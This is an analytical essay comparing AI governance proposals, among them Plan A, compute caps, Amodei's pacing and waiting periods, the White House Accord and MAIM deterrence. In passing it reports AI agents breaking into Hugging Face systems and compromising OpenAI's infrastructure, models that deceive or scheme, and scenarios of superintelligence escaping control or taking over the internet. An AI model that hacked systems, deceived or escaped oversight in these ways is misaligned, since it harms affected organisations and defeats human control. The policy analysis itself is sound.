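Plan A chooses the option in the first row. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the appeal as a chance to "learn what's scary and stop doing that". A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion feared that researchers would instead discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Google helped OpenAI and Anthropic succeed by publishing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The participant would limit advanced research to people with security clearances and punish leaks.

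The authors reply that Plan A does restrain algorithmic research. Regulators would limit it, and companies would have less reason to invest in discoveries that competitors could copy at once. Another participant doubted that companies would lose much incentive, since researchers like to publish and companies would attract more of them by allowing it. Dean reportedly found this convincing and agreed that the restraint would have to come mostly from regulation. Kokotajlo worries that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. And if only Washington and Beijing knew about a very efficient algorithm, either could run it in secret.

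Openness fits poorly with the plan's aim of making progress reversible. Governments can destroy new chips if the deal collapses, but they cannot recall a published method. The plan still favors openness because its authors expect regulation to keep discoveries slow and the hidden supply of chips to stay small. If either expectation proved wrong, publication would help those who cheat on the deal.

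### Limiting computing power instead

Davidson would reverse the plan's priorities by limiting new computing power and allowing more progress in software. If the deal collapsed, the danger would then be smaller because fewer chips would be available for a sudden race. One participant in the online discussion calls a similar approach "Plan A*" and thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of chips could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another would go further and destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild.

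The second critic used a story to illustrate the difficulty of regulating algorithms. An Indian company publishes a vague paper on a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use. American academics suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter, but their regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to deal with. By the time officials respond, companies elsewhere have copied the method. A later test suggests that it makes models more likely to scheme, and the president has to persuade other leaders to abandon a method that everyone already uses. The critic doubted that such a regulatory system could slow progress by more than half, and thought governments would be much better at controlling physical objects such as chips.

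Kokotajlo calls Davidson's version "a very reasonable alternative". He prefers his own because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because safety research and economic growth both need chips. He also argues that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a greater advantage in a world that had dismantled its chip industry than in one full of supervised data centres. The critic thinks that intelligence agencies would probably find such a project and that its chips would wear out in about five years.

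The choice between Plan A and a compute cap depends on how well regulators can judge research. Kokotajlo's greatest fear about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous, and the plan requires them to make many approval decisions. A compute cap requires fewer such decisions but, like MIRI's limits, would become less effective as algorithms improved.

### Prospects for adoption

In July 2026 the authors put the chance that governments would adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo took some hope from about 100 war games the group had run. In a number of them, the players representing the United States and China agreed to shut down AI, but usually after a superintelligent system had escaped control. He also pointed out that the Trump administration had abruptly moved from opposing AI regulation to blocking the deployment of a Claude model. But in September Trump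 rejected global control of AI at the United Nations, which suggests that a willingness to intervene does not necessarily lead to a deal.

The scenario's schedule may also be too late by its authors' standards. Kokotajlo's median forecast in July was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, but a president elected in November 2028 would not take office until January 2029.

Kokotajlo now thinks the plan should have begun with American regulation, partly because of a critique by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Many Americans already want strict rules whatever China does, so the United States could act first and invite China to match it. It could, for example, require frontier companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that this would slow progress by 25% to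 50%. China might catch up a little, but he expects its developers to slow down too because they copy so much from American companies.

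## Pacing led by companies and democracies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something close to acting at home first and then inviting China to follow. He calls this pacing. Unlike a pause, it lets developers keep improving their models, but slowly enough for safety research and outside checks to keep up.

The difference between pausing and pacing matters most when progress is accelerating. Suppose developers would need two years at their old speed to reach a dangerous capability. At twice that speed, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, they would need one. A six-month pause would extend this to eighteen months, and a limit that restored the old speed would extend it to two years. A pause is easier to check, though, because an inspector only has to find out whether a training run is under way, while pacing requires measuring how quickly models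 are improving.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition with a single request. They want the US government to support an international effort to build the technical means and institutions to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison).

All 1,134 people who signed on the first day worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list that day and counted 267 anonymous signatures, almost a quarter of the total (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The number of signatories later rose to 1,324. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

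Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees who signed the petition wanted tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They proposed no date or compute cap, and signing did not commit them or their employers to slow down. People who disagree about when to slow down could therefore easily sign. The request is still useful, even if nobody uses the tools for years, because monitoring systems take time to build.

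Some politicians wanted more than the petition asked for. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition*, Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) backed the signatories in August but called for mandatory rules. The employees had asked the government to act, but in a September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies themselves to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

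### Amodei's three steps

Amodei came to this position gradually. In June 2026, Anthropic wanted AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, 2026). That month Amodei also called for mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). By September he wanted to slow down.

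Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a personal forecast, and the agents at Hugging Face did nothing close to what he describes.

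His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
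2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once and has since begun working with evaluators. The other two depend on competitors and governments.

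Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, provided developers use the time for alignment. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or autonomous agents. He likens research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and act autonomously, so researchers can now study these behaviours.

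Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so neither his estimate nor Amodei’s shorter one has much evidence behind it. Acting on Amodei’s estimate risks building superintelligence before developers can control it, while acting on Lifland’s risks waiting longer than necessary.

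### Why Amodei rejects a pause

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

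The worry about authoritarian states counts against a pause that China does not join and, less strongly, against pacing by democracies alone. Both policies delay the benefits of AI. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether companies can make AI safe while they continue to improve it.

Before the second essay appeared, the mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the driver ought to stop. The comparison holds if nobody can tell how close the edge is. Amodei would answer that tests and evaluators give companies some warning, but METR had difficulty establishing whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, which suggests that the warning may be unclear.

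Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Even a short pause would therefore serve a limited purpose.

### Five principles for a law

The November essay turns pacing into an outline for American legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Its first three principles would give outsiders more information and some control:

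- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the danger to the public was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.

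Lifland supports all three. He also supports the power to block models, although he expects disputes over its use because the science of risk assessment is still weak. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum from mundane jobs, such as writing code to filter data, to the complete form, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of the complete form and that no company should allow it.

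To draw a line between these extremes, he proposes a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

The fifth principle would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would slow research without requiring officials to decide whether a particular model was safe enough.

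Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed and to leave existing liability for harm in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but may meet resistance from the White House.

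### How much time a waiting period would gain

A company might try to avoid the speed limit by making many small improvements, none significant on its own. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes to prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. The waiting period would start when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The developer could then test the model for safety and continue training it, but could not use it internally for anything else. In an emergency, the auditor could approve one named model early.

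Even without loopholes, the gain would be modest. Lifland estimated the effect on when AI fully automates AI research and when it can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
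|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The total delay can exceed a single waiting period because companies would have to wait again for each new model. But each wait delays them by less than its full length, since researchers can keep working with the previous model. A 60-day wait would set a company back by about five and a half days if the new model made research 10% faster, and by 30 days if it doubled the speed of research.

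These estimates fall well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock's figures imply that a 60-day rule gains about 2.1 days for each day of waiting, compared with 2.6 for a 14-day rule. Even if the gain per day fell no further, companies would have to wait about 174 days after each model to gain one year. Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement.

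Anthropic is adopting only the 14-day version, as an experiment. During that time it can still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January at the earliest, and will wait longer if its safety and security work falls short, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

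Lifland expects the training delay to set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay may be more useful for the safety and security work it makes possible. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

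### OpenAI's position

OpenAI also says it wants to pace AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in July that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow development as models grew more powerful. He added that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' petition, Axios reported. When Amodei's first essay appeared in September, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of them their chips, disagreed.

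Altman and Amodei differ more over what to do next. Amodei wants to hold back the automation of AI research, while OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Such a system might still work under human supervision, and Amodei's waiting period would only delay its use in capability research. But OpenAI's target gives it a strong reason to oppose a long wait.

The two companies have also slowed down for different reasons. OpenAI paused some training in the summer after its agents compromised its own infrastructure. Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted Anthropic's training delay. Waiting for an incident gives a company firmer evidence that a pause is necessary, but this works only if people can survive the first serious incident and repair the damage.

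Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure of capability, based on how well a model predicts text, that might help regulators define a limit on progress. Cooperating on measurement may be easier than agreeing on how fast AI should advance.

### The White House Accord

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended the meeting.

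The companies promised four layers of oversight for frontier AI, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Amodei sees these measures as similar to his embedded evaluators. They could be much weaker in practice, since an auditor who visits once a year will learn less than an evaluator who works in the building.

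The Accord is voluntary and not legally binding, as Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation. Binding audits would help to enforce a speed limit, but the Accord's commitments concern oversight and don't limit how fast a company develops AI. Trump also backed the construction of more data centres, which would make faster development possible.

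### Whether democracies can slow down first

Amodei claims that coordinated pacing would give developers time without giving up the American lead. According to Parekh's account of the November essay, the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and China is seldom more than six to twelve months behind them.

If Chinese developers keep their pace, each month of American delay shortens the American lead by a month. With a nine-month lead, American companies could progress at three-quarters of their normal speed for three years, or at half speed for eighteen months, before China caught up. Either way, the total delay would be nine months. Democracies therefore cannot delay their progress by more than the length of their lead without losing it.

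By this calculation, the 60-day waiting period is feasible because it would delay superintelligence by about four months, but most of the one to two years that Amodei hopes for is not. The calculation could be too pessimistic if Chinese developers also slowed down, which is plausible because they copy much from American companies. But they might use the time to develop more of their own methods.

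Amodei wants to use export controls to lengthen the United States' lead over China. If the controls slow Chinese companies, American companies can slow down for longer without losing that lead. He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety without relaxing the controls, and he supports three bills on the subject, which Mowshowitz names as the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

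The same controls make the third step of Amodei's plan harder. China's leaders could reasonably see American pacing combined with tighter controls as a plan to keep a comfortable lead. Unless Washington is willing to relax the controls, it also can't trade them for Chinese restraint, and it loses one of its best bargaining tools. Supporters can answer that China will take a deal seriously only if it doubts it can win the race, and that the controls add to this doubt.

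Some evidence suggests that limited cooperation can survive the dispute. Amodei praises the White House for taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents while the controls remained in place. But a hotline does not require either country to slow down or admit inspectors. To get a deal on the pace of development, the United States would probably have to make concessions on chips, perhaps in exchange for verified limits on Chinese training.

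### Self-policing and commercial motives

A leading company that writes its own safety rules can also relax them. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei recommends for a law. The company listed its shares in November, and The Straits Times pointed to investor pressure on Anthropic to release the models it needs to keep up. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay. The rise may have had other causes, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the wait to cost much.

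In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects strongly to the shorter period of 14 days. He calculates that if six more generations of models separated the start of runaway self-improvement from loss of control, the waits would add 84 days. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay the disaster, whether or not its competitors follow. Amodei could answer that rivals only a few months behind would soon take Anthropic's place. That is a fair reply to the demand that Anthropic stop altogether, but it does not explain why Anthropic could wait 14 days and not 60.

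Amodei proposes a law that would bind Anthropic too, rather than asking the public to rely on voluntary restraint. A speed limit might still protect the leading company, because rivals would have less chance to overtake it. Embedded evaluators would make cheating harder, but the public would benefit only if the evaluators could report what they found. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's autumn assessment, so a law would need to specify what evaluators may publish.

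Anthropic's wider strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that leading also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that competitors copy the race to superintelligence along with the safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

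Amodei's second essay appeared twelve days later. Its waiting period and training delay partly answer the criticism, because they slow work that Anthropic could have continued. But Anthropic describes them as experiments and could end them, just as it has already withdrawn a promise to pause. The criticism therefore strengthens the case for putting the rules into law. It is a weaker argument against the rules themselves, because the government could impose them on Anthropic whatever the company's motives.

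### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they produce, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly might count as one. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Executives who express similar opinions have not necessarily agreed to anything, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the private talks in which companies would work out a real pacing agreement. The state lawmakers' call for a mutual agreement would not protect companies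 from federal law.

Companies given an antitrust waiver to discuss safety might also use the talks to delay competing products or keep prices high. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this problem, and most of those who replied opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify that companies may share incident reports and test methods, while leaving agreements about the timing of new models open to challenge.

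If Congress required every frontier company to wait 60 days, the companies would not need a private agreement with one another. Such a law would also be more stable than a voluntary pact, because no company could gain an advantage by leaving. The companies would still have to persuade Congress to pass it, and Congress cannot bind developers in China.

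## Deterrence and national advantage

American law cannot bind developers in China, so some frameworks focus mainly on rival countries. Some supporters of these frameworks would deter every country from racing to superintelligence by keeping any such project vulnerable to sabotage. Others want their own country to build superintelligence first, or at least to stay far enough ahead to set the terms.

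### Superintelligence Strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) sets out the best-known deterrence plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

The deterrence argument begins with a state that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of its AI, it could use the AI to invent weapons faster than anyone can respond. A way to find every nuclear submarine or shoot down every missile would leave other countries unable to retaliate. If the rival loses control, the AI endangers everyone. Either outcome gives the first state a reason to stop the project, so it doesn't need to decide which is more likely. People who fear conflict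 between states and people who fear loss of control can therefore support the same policy.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research with no human researchers involved. A developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, ten years of development would take one year. They think a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards would probably end in loss of control, and that governments afraid of falling behind might accept a 10% or higher risk of that outcome. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, which is about 33,000 times smaller than 10%.

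A state that feels threatened by another's AI project could start by spying on it, then move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Each stage gives the other government a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They say they are describing a situation that powerful states already face and are not calling for attacks. But they advise states to improve their ability to sabotage AI projects.

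Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has no fixed timeline. A state acts when a rival's project looks dangerous, and each government decides for itself what level of capability should trigger action and whether a rival has reached it. The plan needs no treaty or inspectorate at first, because intelligence agencies and cyber forces already exist. Governments only have to recognise that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage. This appeals to anyone who doubts that negotiators could finish a treaty before superintelligence arrives.

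To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain their stages of response to one another, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals inspect them so that nobody attacks an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. They also want an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. This follows the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences to keep both sides vulnerable. Once relations had improved, countries could allow AI to be used slowly to build more capable AI, under multilateral supervision, and share the benefits. The plan would therefore still need strong international institutions, but later.

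### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Threats of sabotage would do little to restrain terrorists, so the strategy's second part aims to keep them from getting dangerous AI. Governments would treat advanced chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each shipment, inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the buyer said they were, and the chips could report their location and shut down in the wrong country. Governments would also agree to prohibit the release of open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist.

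Hendrycks and colleagues ask companies to protect their model weights from terrorists and disloyal staff, but not from a superpower's spies. They think keeping spies out could take years and would drive away Chinese researchers, who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. Christiano considers the theft of weights by a superpower a reason to pause algorithmic work, but under MAIM it can be stabilising, because a rival that can steal a model has less reason to bomb the building that houses it.

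The third part, competitiveness, covers chip factories, drones, visas for AI scientists and laws for AI agents. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and the main worry is that a Chinese invasion could cut off the West's supply and give China the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want Western governments to subsidise chip factories at home. They oppose a single government project to build superintelligence, because satellites would easily spot it and China would not wait for it to succeed.

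### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches a first strike expects devastating retaliation. MAIM instead relies on a rival acting before superintelligence exists. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), a reply to critics, therefore rejects objections that simply hold MAIM to the standards of nuclear retaliation. The comparison is still useful because it shows what MAIM would need to work.

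| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | A nuclear launch is a distinct event | Companies automate AI research by degrees |
| Detection | Sensors can see missiles coming | Spies have to infer how far a project has got |
| Ability to strike | Retaliation would almost certainly devastate the attacker | Sabotage may only delay the project |
| Survival after an attack | Surviving weapons make the threat credible | Surviving research makes the threat weaker |
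| Control of escalation | Fear of destruction discourages the first strike | Limited sabotage could grow into a war |

**Red lines.** Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. AI already does part of Anthropic's research with little supervision, and there is no obvious point between partial and full automation at which a rival should act.

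Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, though the exact threshold has never been tested. But attacking a power grid is a deliberate hostile act that a government can choose not to commit, while a company can drift into full automation by improving its tools, perhaps before its government notices.

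AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two mistakes American officials could make in trying to detect a Chinese bid for superintelligence. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for such a bid, and sabotage it. Or they might count the chips correctly and miss a more important new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 because the company had needed much less computing power than they expected. Spying also looks much the same whether a country wants to monitor a rival's project or copy it.

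METR's study of Anthropic suggests the problem is serious. Even with the company's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for how much AI progress there had sped up, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, and that inspections could give states better information. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that this is circular, because a state needs a credible threat to win inspections but may not know when to carry out that threat without them.

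**Ability to strike.** Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could stop a determined country. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Developers can restore a damaged AI model from a saved copy. In war games that Abecassis took part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both countries continued more slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues have a good answer for the largest data centres, which are hard to hide and would take three to five times as long to build underground, but their answer is less convincing for a project spread over many sites.

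Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, noticed a further weakness. A government that gives up its project loses roughly as much as if a rival destroyed it, so it may as well try. Suppose winning would be worth 100 times the cost of the project. If failure means losing only the project, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeds 1%, so sabotage has to work more than 99% of the time to deter it. If failure also brings other losses worth nine times the project, sabotage has to work only about 91% of the time. MIRI's essay concludes that MAIM would probably require threats against things other than AI, which would make war more likely.

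**Survival of the target's research.** In the Cold War, each side felt safer because some of its weapons would survive an attack. Mazarr, one of Rehman's co-authors at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses this logic because it depends on a successful first strike. If a strike destroyed a data centre, researchers would still remember their methods, and copies of the weights might survive elsewhere. The attacker might then have to strike again, against a country that had learned to hide its work.

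**Control of escalation.** Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threat of retaliation might deter the attacks themselves. American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race but warns that if data centres became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with both sides ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence.

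### Whether the threat would slow anyone down

Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply is that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. In their view, states would spy on each other, misjudge each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had named the practice. They think agreed stages of response and regular talks would make these dangers easier to manage. They add that MAIM can be useful even against a country determined to race, because that country would have to spend money on defences and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

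The reply works for bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, which would be dangerous under any plan, but it does not settle whether countries should leave their data centres exposed. Mazarr recommends instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer to make the AI industry resilient rather than try to win the race or slow it.

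This disagreement is mainly about how suddenly superintelligence would give a country an advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so no country would get a chance to disarm its rivals. Epoch AI's finding that recent acceleration is mainly in programming and mathematics fits this view. But if AI did start improving itself at a runaway pace, a country that had promised not to interfere would have to break that promise or accept the consequences.

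Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates the chance that MAIM will work in practice. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

The figures are personal judgements, but they help separate what is likely to happen from what governments should do. Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default, but if Delaney is right, threats of sabotage would probably not slow AI development unless governments worked hard to make them effective. Whether governments should do so depends on how one compares a nuclear war with an uncontrolled race. Someone who thinks researchers cannot solve alignment without a long delay may accept more risk of conflict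 to get that delay.

### The case for a national lead

Supporters of a national lead also expect superintelligence to bring enormous power, but they conclude that a democracy should have it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In his view, the United States could give up part of its lead to do extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

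The argument has four premises:

1. Whoever develops superintelligence first will gain a decisive advantage.
2. A democracy would use that advantage better than an authoritarian state would.
3. The democracy can get and keep a lead without provoking an attack or losing its models to spies.
4. It will spend enough of the lead on safety.

The first premise may be too strong. RAND researchers argue that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption. The second premise has wide appeal because few people in democracies want an authoritarian government to control the world's most powerful technology. Rendall and colleagues accept that Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule was reasonable, but point out that a monopoly could also help a dictator take power inside the United States.

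The third premise conflicts with MAIM. A country that believes the first premise has a strong reason to attack before a rival succeeds, so a more persuasive case for racing makes the race more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues say Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that China would not launch a preventive war and that the United States could then intimidate, disarm or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. They think a preventive war against a nuclear power is hard to imagine while its AI work looks harmless, but more likely once an intelligence explosion is plainly under way.

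American policy supports gaining a lead in AI more clearly than using that lead to improve safety. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, treats regulation partly as an obstacle to beating competitors. In September 2026 Trump insisted that the United States would stay ahead of China and everyone else.

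Rendall and colleagues conclude that the administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. This is a little harsh, since in 2026 the administration blocked the deployment of a Claude model and obtained promises of safety audits in the White House Accord. But neither step commits the government to slow down once it is far enough ahead, which is how Aschenbrenner's plan was supposed to make the lead safe.

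### Export controls as strategy

Hendrycks and colleagues support export controls on AI chips mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and small hostile states. China shares that interest, and they hope it would guard its own chips in the same way. They compare this to American help in securing the nuclear and chemical materials left behind by the Soviet Union, which made both the United States and Russia safer.

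Supporters of an American lead want controls that slow China's AI development. Amodei wants such controls partly so that American companies can also go more slowly without losing their lead. Chips are easier to control than algorithms, and Delaney notes that a chip shortage might hold China back even if it stole the best American models, because it could run fewer copies of them.

Denying chips to China can undermine efforts to track them, because China is less likely to help with a tracking system designed to deny it chips. Denial also makes deterrence less stable, because the threat to a state comes from the gap between its own AI and its rival's. Controls that widen this gap can give the United States more time, but they also give China more reason to consider sabotage and make an attack on US data centres more likely.

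Washington has not pursued either aim consistently. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, which is hard to square with a belief that the winner takes everything. Selling chips abroad may serve national advantage in another way, by earning money for American suppliers and keeping foreign customers dependent on them. But a government that sells chips to China cannot also rely on a chip shortage there to protect its lead.

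### Why a lead may not prevent loss of control

A lead in AI protects a country from its rivals, but not from its own AI. If an American company builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, China being a year behind makes little difference. The lead reduces this danger only if Americans use it to make the system safe, and it may be too short for that. It is probably shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work, and Lifland would allow much longer for it.

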